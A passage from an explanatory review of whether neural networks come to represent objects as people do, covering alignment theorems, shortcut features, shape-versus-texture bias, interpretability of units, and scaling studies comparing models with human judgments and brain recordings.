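Yamins and Nayebi call each unit's direction in the layer's space an axis. An axis is used if its unit's sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives the unit's output a nonzero weight. If the sum is always positive, the ReLU never changes it, and if the sum is always negative, the output is always zero. In both cases the network could compute the same outputs without that unit's ReLU. Exact duplicates count as one axis.

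The measure of difficulty, m, is the smallest number of used axes in the layer with which a network of the given design can solve the task to a chosen accuracy. Yamins and Nayebi proved that if two networks solve the task and are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then

share of axes that match ≥ m/d

where d is the number of units in the layer. If d is 512 and m is 384, at least 75% of the axes must match. If the task needs only 50 used axes, the guarantee drops to about 10%.

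The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU. A unit's output stays flat until its sum reaches zero, then rises in a straight line. The next layer adds up these outputs, so its values also bend at every input where a used unit's sum is zero. In the example, the next layer's values bend along x = 0 and y = 0 in the first network, and along x = −y and x = y in the second. An affine map can stretch or turn these values as a whole, but it can't remove a bend or move it to other inputs, so the two next layers cannot be weakly aligned.

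When the next layers are weakly aligned, the two networks' bends must all occur at the same inputs. A unit bends where its sum is zero, and these inputs form a flat boundary in the layer's space. Each used unit in one network must therefore share its boundary with a unit in the other. Two affine functions that are zero on the same flat boundary are multiples of each other, which makes the two units counterparts. A network that solves the task has at least m used units, so at least m of its d axes match.

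Real networks never align exactly, so an approximate version of the theorem subtracts from m/d a penalty that grows with the mismatch at the two layers.

### From the last layer back to the first

This theorem starts from networks that are already aligned at neighbouring layers. A further theorem shows how such alignment could arise from alignment at the last layer alone in minimal networks, which have no redundant units. The last layer's values are weighted sums of the nonlinear functions computed by the layer before. In a minimal network, almost always only one set of functions can add up to those values. So if the last layers of two minimal networks are weakly aligned, the units one layer earlier must match. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, back towards the input, a process Yamins and Nayebi call zippering.

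Two classifiers can label every photograph correctly without agreeing at the last layer. If they score the wrong labels differently, there may be no affine map between their last layers.

Small mismatches at the last layer can also grow on the way back. For an earlier layer with d units, the approximate theorem guarantees that the share of matching units is at least

1 − e²·P/((1 − θ)²·d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, with 1 for perfect agreement. Each step back can multiply the mismatch by up to a factor L, and P is the product of the squares of these factors. In an invented example with d = 512, θ = 0.9 and L = 2 at every step, P is 1,024 over five steps, and a guarantee of 75% requires e to be below about 0.035. Over ten steps, e must be below about 0.001. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for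 standard designs, so the strength of the guarantee in real networks is unknown.

The value of m is also unknown for real tasks. It is a minimum over all networks of a given design, so counting the axes one trained network uses gives only an upper limit. Yamins and Nayebi expect m to be a moderate or high share of the layer's width, because larger models keep improving, which suggests that their additional units are useful. They propose testing this by removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

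The argument further assumes that networks are minimal, which real networks and brains may not be. It also assumes that training doesn't favour the rare weight settings for which zippering fails, and Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would. The proofs need inputs that fill a continuous region, because scattered points don't fix the exact position of a bend. For transformers, the design behind most current language models, the strong result covers units inside each block but not the main stream of values that runs between blocks.

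Two networks with perfect strong alignment can still have different human-alignment scores. Suppose both have the same two units, one separating animals from tools and the other separating grass from indoor backgrounds. In the first network, a dog on grass has the values (2, 1), a cat indoors (2, −1) and a hammer on grass (−2, 1). The dog is a distance of 2 from the cat and 4 from the hammer, so the hammer is the odd one out.

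The second network has a background unit three times as strong, and its next layer compensates with a weight a third as large. Both networks give the same answers, and their units match perfectly. But in the second network the dog is at distance 6 from the cat and still 4 from the hammer, so the cat is the odd one out. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that such differences can dominate an RSA score, and they describe ways to remove them before comparing networks.

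### Harder tasks in trained networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 small networks that process a sequence one step at a time. Each network learned to remember signals, compare two pulses, produce a wave of a given frequency or track a position. For each version of a task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random weights and stopped them at a similar loss.

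They made the tasks harder by adding more signals to handle at once, lengthening the delay between two pulses, or asking for a second answer. The last change fits Cao and Yamins's definition well, because any network that gives both answers also solves the original task. On the harder versions, the networks' activity changed over time in more similar ways, and the networks responded more consistently to trials longer than those in training. Their weights became less similar, but different weights can carry out the same computation.

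Huang and colleagues found that the factors that constrained the networks' dynamics did not constrain their representations in the same way, which is the important result for comparisons with people. The experiments are therefore good evidence that hard tasks make networks compute in similar ways, but weaker evidence that these tasks make networks arrange items in similar ways.

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen found that networks agreed less when trained on a task that was harder in the everyday sense. They made pictures of simple objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks to name one of these properties. Texture was harder than shape. Two networks trained on texture had an average RSA similarity of 0.408, compared with 0.624 for two trained on shape. Even two untrained networks agreed more than the texture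 networks, at 0.619.

Neither task is harder than the other by Cao and Yamins's definition, because a network that recognises textures need not recognise shapes. The result therefore does not refute the principle, but it shows that a task can be difficult to learn and still allow many arrangements, as with the "one or the other but not both" calculation.

### From agreement among networks to agreement with people

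Even if all networks that solve some hard task arrange objects in the same way, they would match people only if human vision had to solve the same task, or one that requires the same distinctions. People also use their eyes to grasp things, find their way and judge what others are about to do, and few need to tell 120 dog breeds apart. A task that forces every network to separate the breeds could make them more like one another and less like most people.

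The success of eight-class training does not directly contradict the theorems, because m counts used axes, not classes, and nobody has measured m for either task. That success is harder to reconcile with the original definition. When Mehta and Bonner took broad classes from WordNet, each class was a group of ImageNet categories. A network that solves the 1,000-class task can therefore solve the broad one by merging its answers, so the 1,000-class task is at least as hard. Yet training on the broad classes gave the closer match to human similarity judgments. Either the trained networks were too far from ideal solutions for the principle to apply, or the extra distinctions made them less like the human arrangement.

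*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) examined the same step by comparing 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. Of these models, 26 had the same basic design and were trained on the same collection of indoor photographs, but for different tasks. The models that matched the scans best overall included one that learned to predict hidden parts of videos, one that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, and CLIP. For most brain regions, several models scored about as well as the best one, so we can't tell from a high score which task, if any, a model shares with the brain.

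The researchers then used a stricter test. They took one person's activity in a brain region, such as V4 in the visual cortex, and measured its similarity to every visual region in another person's brain. The pattern of scores was very stable from person to person. A model layer that resembled V4 should produce the same pattern, but even top-ranked models often failed, and models with equivalent scores on the usual test differed sharply on this one. The results show that models can solve demanding visual tasks, and score well on the usual comparison, without being organised as the brain is. They don't show whether the models share people's categories, because the test concerns brain activity.

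Under the broader Platonic representation hypothesis, networks trained on different tasks in the same world also converge on similar representations. Yamins and Nayebi, however, expect much less agreement in that case than between two networks that solve the same task.

### Two features that predict the same label

A task that looks hard can have an easy solution, such as reading the coloured tags that reveal each photograph's label in the earlier imagined example. Because m is the smallest number of used axes that can solve the task, it depends on the easiest solution, not the one people have in mind. If reading the tags took ten used axes in a layer of 512, the theorem would guarantee a match for only 2% of the axes. The tag is an extreme case of a shortcut, an easy cue that predicts the training labels but is not the property people meant.

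Hermann and Lampinen tested which cue a network learns when two are available. They first fitted linear probes to untrained networks, whose weights are random. An object's colour could be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (one that applies the same small filters across the whole picture). Shape was harder to decode, and texture was harder still.

In the next training sets, two properties each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every square blue. After training, the networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, as they had before training. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less well represented property harder to read from the network, even though that property predicted every label.

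One possible reason, based on Hong and colleagues' proof about ears and coats, is that once the easier feature has brought the loss close to zero, the other feature barely grows. But the loss alone can't explain why a network would use an easy cue instead of a more reliable hard one.

Hermann and Lampinen found such a case with inputs made of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each input contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could compute, and the other half contained a hard feature of the "one or the other but not both" kind. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched it, and tested how much the network relied on each feature by making the other useless.

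When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the network relied on the hard one, so 256 training examples were enough to learn it. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on it than on the hard one, even though the hard feature still predicted the label better. If the two features make errors independently, they disagree on 26% of examples, and the hard one is right in 69% of those, so a network that follows the easy feature in these cases loses accuracy.

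### Complexity, order and frequency

In the networks just described, two features compete to predict one label. A network that has to report both features can't rely on only one, but the easy one still takes up more of its representation (50% of the variance versus 5%, as mentioned earlier). *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* investigates why.

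One possible cause is that the network learns the easy feature first. To test this, the researchers trained networks to master the hard feature alone, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance.

The other possible cause is that a hard feature can be represented in more ways. A network that computes it from several intermediate results may represent those results strongly and the final answer only weakly. The researchers therefore counted all the variance that depended in any way on the hard feature's inputs. This correction alone left a large gap between the easy and hard features. Combined with training on the hard feature first, it removed the gap completely, and in some cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one, so training order and complexity both contribute to the gap.

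Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, even though the networks identified both kinds perfectly. A network can therefore identify a rare feature as accurately as a common one, while the rare feature has little effect on which examples the network treats as similar.

An easy feature usually dominates, but the design of the network and the form of the task can reverse the order. With pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks gave colour the largest share, as expected. ResNets, in which some connections skip layers, gave the largest share to shape, although they learned shape most slowly. When the pictures contained three objects and the labels had only two values, ResNets also favoured colour and texture over shape. In simple networks, one combination of training settings gave the hard feature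 a slight advantage.

The imbalance can affect later training. The researchers froze networks that had learned both features and trained new classifiers on their representations. Both features predicted the new labels equally well, but when both were highly reliable, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A shortcut can therefore appear in a second stage of training even if the network learned the harder feature correctly in the first.

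### Texture and shape in image classifiers

In photographs, texture is a plausible shortcut because a small patch of fur or elephant skin may be enough to identify the animal, while recognising its shape means combining information from a larger area. But texture is not necessarily the easier cue in every set of images. In Hermann and Lampinen's artificial pictures, the networks favoured shape.

The usual test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018, shows a network pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the formula for the score:

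shape bias = N_shape/(N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of pictures the network classifies by shape, and N_texture is the number it classifies by texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people choose the shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

These numbers probably overstate the difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the test pictures are hard to recognise. When they asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

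The formula also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The test allows only 16 answers. When Kim and colleagues instead allowed all the labels that ImageNet-trained networks can output, the networks identified the shape correctly in 4% of the pictures on average, and the texture in 21%.

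Backgrounds also distort the score. The usual pictures have the misleading texture behind the object as well as on it. *Visual Anagrams* describes a version without the background texture, which raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as special training against texture did on the usual pictures. Removing the background texture should make little difference if the score measures sensitivity to shape.

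Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 pictures that show shape and texture separately. They chose ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each picture's score is one divided by the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all labels, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average shape and texture scores.

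| Model | Usual test | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Texture preference 0.77 | Texture preference 0.49 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion captioned images | Significant shape preference in 1 of 3 versions | In 3 of 3 |
| DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels | Significant shape preference in 3 of 3 versions | In 3 of 3 |

The score of 0.49 does not prove that ResNet-50 treats shape and texture equally in ordinary photographs. The replacement test never puts the two cues in conflict, and the researchers took the shapes and textures from different classes, which they chose partly because they were easy to recognise. A network could recognise each cue equally well on its own and still follow the texture when the two disagree. *The Shape of Events* (2026) makes the related point that, in the usual test, preferring one cue when the two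 conflict does not show that a network relies strictly on that cue.

On both tests, the large models are closer to people than ResNet-50. They differ from it in size, design, training data and method, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. Some smaller experiments are more specific. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision models still followed texture on small pictures with conflicting cues, while models that also learned from language moved clearly towards shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet*, networks trained with a visual diet modelled on human development relied more on shape than networks trained on the same image collections without it.

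A human-like network should not ignore texture altogether, since people use it too. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. They found the same pattern within the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, though they compared only three versions of each.

### When difficulty helps

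The 32 versions of ResNet-50, which all had the same design and learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, also help separate two ways of making a task harder. Some training methods made texture a less reliable guide by distorting it, mixing or masking parts of the pictures, or combining one object's shape with another's texture and requiring the network to name the shape. Another method, contrastive learning, trained networks to represent a picture the same way after changes such as blurring. On the replacement test, all of these methods significantly increased the preference for shape.

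Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, makes the task harder without singling out texture. On the replacement test, the 12 networks trained this way showed no significant change in preference and were no more sensitive to either cue. The usual test showed a large shift towards shape, so this result depends on which test is better. If the replacement test is better, added difficulty helps only when it stops the easy cue from working. The CoinRun researchers reached a similar view after finding that more varied pictures did not give their agents more recognisable visual features.

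Without the easy cue, a network has to learn another feature that predicts the labels, and which features work depends on how the pictures were labelled. Training on pictures with conflicting cues moves a network towards shape because the people who made the training set labelled them by shape. When Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet to name textures instead, texture became easier to decode from its representation and shape became harder to decode.

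## Scaling vision models and measuring them against people

Developers usually improve a vision model by giving it more weights and more training images. This makes the model more accurate, but it may or may not bring its concepts closer to human ones. Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team studying the inner workings of neural networks, drew his conjecture about this as a curve. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

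### Olah's curve

The curve shows how easily people can understand models of increasing strength. It starts high because a simple model, such as a linear regression, is just a short list of weights. It then drops because, in Olah's explanation, middling models can't express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones that only roughly match them. Stronger models can express the real concepts, so the curve rises again until about human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah guessed, the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien to people.

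Olah later listed his evidence for the curve in a comment on another forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. For recognising handwritten digits, a network without a hidden layer is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks trained on small pictures are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1, a later image classifier, is easier still. Olah called these observations unsystematic, and he described the curve, which he had drawn for a talk in about 2017, as a "vague intuition".

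He also offered other explanations. Networks may overfit less when the data are harder, which would fit the CoinRun agents, whose features became interpretable only after training on many levels. Stronger networks may also use less superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units, so one unit responds to several unrelated things. The pattern may also be specific to vision.

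Neel Nanda, who also studies the insides of networks, thought it was. He pointed out that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, while tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer models might belong to the easy start of the curve, with the large models of the time still in the valley. But almost any comparison can be made to fit the curve this way unless someone says beforehand where each model lies on it. Vision models allow a better test because Olah had placed two named networks on the rising part.

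### What people can tell from single units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image classifiers. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. If the curve was still rising at this point, the newer networks should have been easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

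The researchers picked 767 units at random. For each unit, online workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Most differences between networks were not significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Units were no easier to understand in networks that were more accurate or that classified pictures more like people do.

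Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply, so people had understood what activates a unit most but not how it usually behaves.

Training data may also have an effect that the averages don't show. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were much easier to understand than units in earlier ones. The same designs trained on ImageNet showed this pattern only weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large training sets may make later layers easier to understand and earlier layers harder.

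*Capability ≠ Interpretability* found a flaw in the test. Someone who can't tell what a unit detects may still see what it doesn't detect, and choose by elimination. To measure this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had originally scored higher, at 83% to 80%, but the transformer had the larger gain over these new baselines, at about 27 points to ResNet-50's 23.

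The paper replaced the test with one that has no wrong option to eliminate. It also tested features rather than single units, which may each respond to several things. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, found these features by splitting each model's activity into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Participants studied examples of one feature, then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, a transformer trained with labels scored 86. Four models of similar size, trained on broader data or without labels, scored lower: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) 71.4 and DINOv2 71.

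The paper's results suggest that these four models' scores have more to do with where their features respond in a picture than with the features being "superhuman", which is one reading in the paper and would put the models on the far side of Olah's peak. The scores depended strongly on whether a feature responded to a small area of the picture or to large, scattered ones. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was one of the most accurate models and did much better than DINOv2. With only six models, accuracy had no significant correlation with the scores.

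### Similarity judgments and ImageNet accuracy

A network can arrange objects as people do even if nobody can interpret its units. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues made the first systematic study of what brings these arrangements closer to human ones. They compared the odd-one-out accuracy of a wide range of published networks on THINGS with their accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.099, so ImageNet accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in odd-one-out accuracy.

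The researchers also made odd-one-out triplets from the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, where the groups determine the right answer without any human judgment. Better ImageNet classifiers did much better on these triplets. Improvement on ImageNet thus carried over to another official set of categories but hardly at all to the comparisons people make, and the odd-one-out format doesn't explain the difference.

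To find out what did matter, the researchers looked at smaller sets of networks that differed in fewer ways:

| What varied | Effect on odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of weights, within a family of networks | None visible |
| Design, with the same training objective | Little, although ImageNet accuracy varied |
| Training objective, with the same design (ResNet-50) | Substantial |
| Training data | Larger and more varied collections generally did better |

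The training objective also affected agreement with people among networks trained without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 teach a network to represent altered views of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. These two methods produced better agreement with people than three methods that do not directly contrast one picture with another, even though those three methods were more accurate on ImageNet.

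The researchers then fitted their linear probe to the human choices. Scores rose, but the correlation with ImageNet accuracy reached only 0.222, and larger networks still had no advantage. The best models were trained on captioned images or, in one case, on a private collection of about 3 billion labelled images. They scored between 60% and 61.5%, below the ceiling of 67.22%.

The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, and this sixteenfold increase brought no visible gain. The models also differed in design and training method, which could hide a small benefit from the extra images. A model fitted directly to the human choices reached about 64%, so there was still room to improve. Muttenthaler and his co-authors concluded that more images alone probably won't close the gap and that training may need another kind of supervision. Later work has raised scores by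 retraining models on human judgments.

The benefit of large collections depended on the concept. For sports equipment and similar objects, models trained on them did far better than all the others. For vehicles, the caption-trained models were among the worst before probing, and ResNets trained on ImageNet with a particular loss were the best.

### What newer models score

More recent tests use different triplets or scoring, so their results can't be compared directly with the 60% to 61.5% plateau. In 2024, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested newer vision models on their separate sets of broad, fine and boundary triplets. On the boundaries between categories, the best model matched people's majority choice 93.7% of the time, above the 89.2% agreement among people. On broad distinctions, the models scored between 36.1% and 57.4%, compared with 61.9% agreement among people. The lowest score,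 from a vision transformer trained to classify images, is barely above chance.

This contrast helps explain why ImageNet accuracy predicts so little. Classification training rewards a network for separating categories, which these networks do very well, but it doesn't directly reward placing a lizard nearer to a dog than to a leaf of the same colour, the kind of comparison most random triplets require. Two versions of Google's Gemini, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

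Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 500 THINGS triplets to 45 models. They counted how often each model made the most common human choice. The vision models answered through the cosines of their representations, and the chatbots answered in words. Some of the scores were:

| Model | Agreement with the most common human choice |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 54.6% |
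| GPT-5.4 Pro | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4% |
| CLIP | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% |

A model that always chose the same position would score 39%, and each score has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points. Ten of the 23 commercial chatbots beat CLIP, the best of the vision models. Size does not explain the order, since GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of its family, came second. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro may reflect how the models work out their answers more than how they represent objects.

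Athreya and Malladi give 86.3% as the ceiling. This is how often people repeated their own answers, so a model could match the most common answer more often than that.

Two other papers tested models on their own sets of pictures. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, SigLIP scored 47.1% on triplets shown with additional pictures as context. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.0% on an odd-one-out test. The 2026 paper also reports that in most model families, agreement with people rises with the size of the underlying model. This conflicts with the 2022 finding, but the 2022 study measured general-purpose networks, while the 2026 paper was developing a method for judging similarity.

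### Six hundred networks trained from scratch

Published networks differ in many ways at once. To vary one thing at a time, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks themselves for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. (The ventral stream is the brain pathway that recognises objects.) The designs ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers and included 33 versions of ResNet-18 with altered width or depth. The networks were trained on 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category, or on all the images available.

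Gokce and Schrimpf gave each network five scores. Four measured how well the network predicted recordings from successive areas of the primate visual system, from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). For each area, they fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the recorded responses, then tested the map's predictions on other pictures. The fifth score was for behaviour. They trained a simple classifier on the network's representation, used it to identify the objects in 240 pictures, and correlated its pattern of confusions with that of primates. They divided every score by the highest one achievable, so a perfect score would be 1.

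Two formulas describe how the scores rose with the amount of computation in training:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

brain data: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in units of 10^13, so a training run of 10^19 operations has C = 10^6. For behaviour, C^(−0.06) is 10^(−0.36), or 0.437, and the score is 1 − 1.4 × 0.437 = 0.39. For the brain data, C^(−0.16) is 10^(−0.96), or 0.110, and the score is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.110 = 0.42.

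| Operations | C | Behaviour | Brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 10^6 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10^21 | 10^8 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

A hundred times as much computation adds 0.15 to the behaviour score and only 0.03 to the score for brain data. The brain score is already close to its limit of 0.48. The behaviour curve's limit is a perfect score, but each hundredfold increase in computation closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap. If the formula held that far, a score of 0.9 would take about 10^32 operations, a hundred billion times the larger run in the table. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

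Networks trained without labels showed the same split between behaviour and brain data. Scale raised scores for later brain areas more than for early ones. Convolutional networks such as ResNet had fairly high brain scores even before training, while vision transformers needed much more data to catch up. With enough data, all the designs reached similar scores.

### More images or more weights

To compare images with weights, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a formula with a separate term for each:

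1 − S = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of images the network processes in training, counting repeats. E is the part of the gap that remains at any scale. The next term is the part due to having too few weights, and the last is the part due to too few images.

The amount of computation depends on N × D, so doubling either increases it by about the same amount. The split is best when a small percentage increase in N closes as much of the gap as the same percentage increase in D, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. In their fit, α is more than twice β, so adding weights stops helping sooner than adding images, and most of any additional computation should go to images. They recommend increasing D in proportion to C^0.7 and N in proportion to C^0.3. With a hundred times as much computation, a developer would use about 25 times as many images and four times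 as many weights.

The other estimates also favour adding data over enlarging the networks. When only the networks grow, the average score levels off at about 0.44. It levels off at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet, a collection of images of everyday objects, when only the training set grows. These differences are small. Four of the five scores in the average come from brain data, so the advice may not be the best for matching human behaviour.

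Most of the networks made 100 passes through their training set in batches of 512, so those with more images also trained for far more steps. One image for each ImageNet category gives about 200 updates to the weights, and the full set gives about 250,000. The formula does not separate the effect of more varied images from the effect of more training steps.

### Which images

The content of the images mattered as well as their number. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with many more categories, scored about as well as their curves predicted. Networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, scored below the curves. Training on endless variations of handwritten digits hardly improved the scores, which fits the earlier results on data diversity.

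EcoSet's makers designed it to resemble human experience. It has more than 1.5 million images in 565 basic-level categories, chosen for their importance to people. Basic-level labels had improved agreement with human similarity ratings in the work of Peterson and colleagues, so one might expect EcoSet to do the same.

Networks trained on EcoSet did about as well as those trained on ImageNet on Gokce and Schrimpf's five scores, and their estimated limit was slightly higher. In the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, however, three EcoSet networks matched human similarity judgments less well than ImageNet networks of the same design, and probing helped them less. In the 2024 study, EcoSet networks had severe difficulty matching human choices on its triplets.

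The EcoSet result shows that categories chosen to suit people are not enough to produce a human-like arrangement. It does not refute the work on basic-level labels, because Peterson and colleagues changed the labels but kept the ImageNet photographs, while EcoSet changes both.

### Confusions and similarities

The two main studies seem to disagree about network size, but they measured different kinds of human behaviour. Muttenthaler and his co-authors found no benefit from larger networks, while Gokce and Schrimpf found that agreement with behaviour keeps improving with scale.

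A confusion depends on which wrong answer is closest to the right one. A person may mistake a dog in poor light for a wolf, but not for a banana. But most THINGS triplets contain three objects that nobody would confuse, such as a dog, a hammer and a banana, and people still have to choose the odd one out. A network could therefore make the same mistakes as people without learning anything about how they compare such dissimilar objects.

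The two abilities did not always go together in the chatbots tested by Athreya and Malladi. The chatbots also had to name 80 objects from black silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi measured whether each model failed on the same silhouettes as people did, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from accuracy alone. Pairs of people averaged 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.589, but matched only 40.4% of human choices on THINGS, about what it would get by always naming the same position. GPT-5-Nano scored only 0.292 on the silhouettes but matched 54.6% of human choices on THINGS.

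The studies also covered different ranges. Some of Gokce and Schrimpf's networks had seen only one image per category and could recognise very little. Their behaviour scores closely followed accuracy, as expected at that end of the range, because a network that can't tell most objects apart can't share people's particular confusions. The published networks in the 2022 study had all finished training on large datasets. Increasing size and data may help a great deal at first and much less by that stage.

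Results on a third kind of behaviour, learning a hidden rule from examples, are more favourable to scale. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) studied it with two tasks in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. In one, 91 participants delivered gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes. For instance, one might want metal objects and the other everything else. On each of 120 trials, participants saw a new THINGS picture, chose a dinosaur, and were told whether the choice was right. In the other task, people learned which of two pictures would earn them more points.

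The researchers trained simple linear models on the same examples, using the representations of 86 networks, and tested how well these linear models predicted people's choices. Representations from larger vision models predicted the choices better (a correlation of 0.48), as did those from models that had seen more images (0.52). The task requires a network to represent the relevant feature in a form a linear model can pick out, but the feature need not dominate the representation. Scale may therefore make more human concepts available without giving them the weight people give them when comparing objects.

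The large models in this comparison were often also trained on the most images and on captions, so the two correlations do not isolate the effect of size or data. Demircan and colleagues partly separated the effect of captions by comparing networks of the same size trained on the same 15 million images. Networks that learned to match images with captions always predicted people better than those that learned only from altered views of the images. But captions carry additional information, so even these networks did not learn from equal data.

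### More accurate and less human

On some measures, agreement with people falls as accuracy rises. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that people and networks use to recognise an object. The human data came from online games in which players marked the most helpful parts, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. For each of 84 networks, the researchers mapped how strongly each pixel affected the network's answer. They correlated this map with the human one and divided the result by the correlation between groups of people.

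The best match was 38%, for DenseNet121. More accurate networks did worse. The most accurate one, with 85.8% on ImageNet, had a match of only 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. As a check, the researchers compared each human map with the average of all the human maps, which mostly favours the centre of the picture. Only half of the networks matched people better than this average did.

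Recordings from the brain gave a similar result. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested how well 135 networks predicted the responses of IT neurons in two monkeys. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to predict these responses less well, and their best-matching units often responded to the background when the neurons responded to faces or objects. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the electrodes were in regions that specialise in faces, but the researchers found the same trend in three other sets of recordings.

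In a later review, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) reported that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted IT neurons better, up to about 70% accuracy. Above that level, predictions got worse as accuracy increased. Agreement with the human maps similarly rose and then fell. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data tended to predict the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, the amount of data, number of weights and type of design made no detectable difference.

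Gokce and Schrimpf's brain scores levelled off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks in similar ways, while Linsley's group used published networks from a decade in which training methods changed. The decline may therefore come from the newer methods rather than from higher accuracy itself. Adding the human maps to the training improved both agreement with people and the prediction of neurons, so the networks' designs do not rule out a better match.

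The rise and fall resembles the far end of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien. But Olah expected the decline to begin around human-level performance, and in the IT data it began at an accuracy that many current networks far exceed. A network that relies on backgrounds or watermarks may also be using a shortcut that people could easily understand, rather than a concept they could not grasp.

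A model can be more accurate than people and still make similar errors. In the silhouette task, 34 of the 45 models named more objects correctly than people did. For 30 of those, the models' errors matched people's less closely than two people's errors typically match each other's. The other four, Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5, were at least as consistent with people as one person is with another.

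## Concepts inside language models of different sizes

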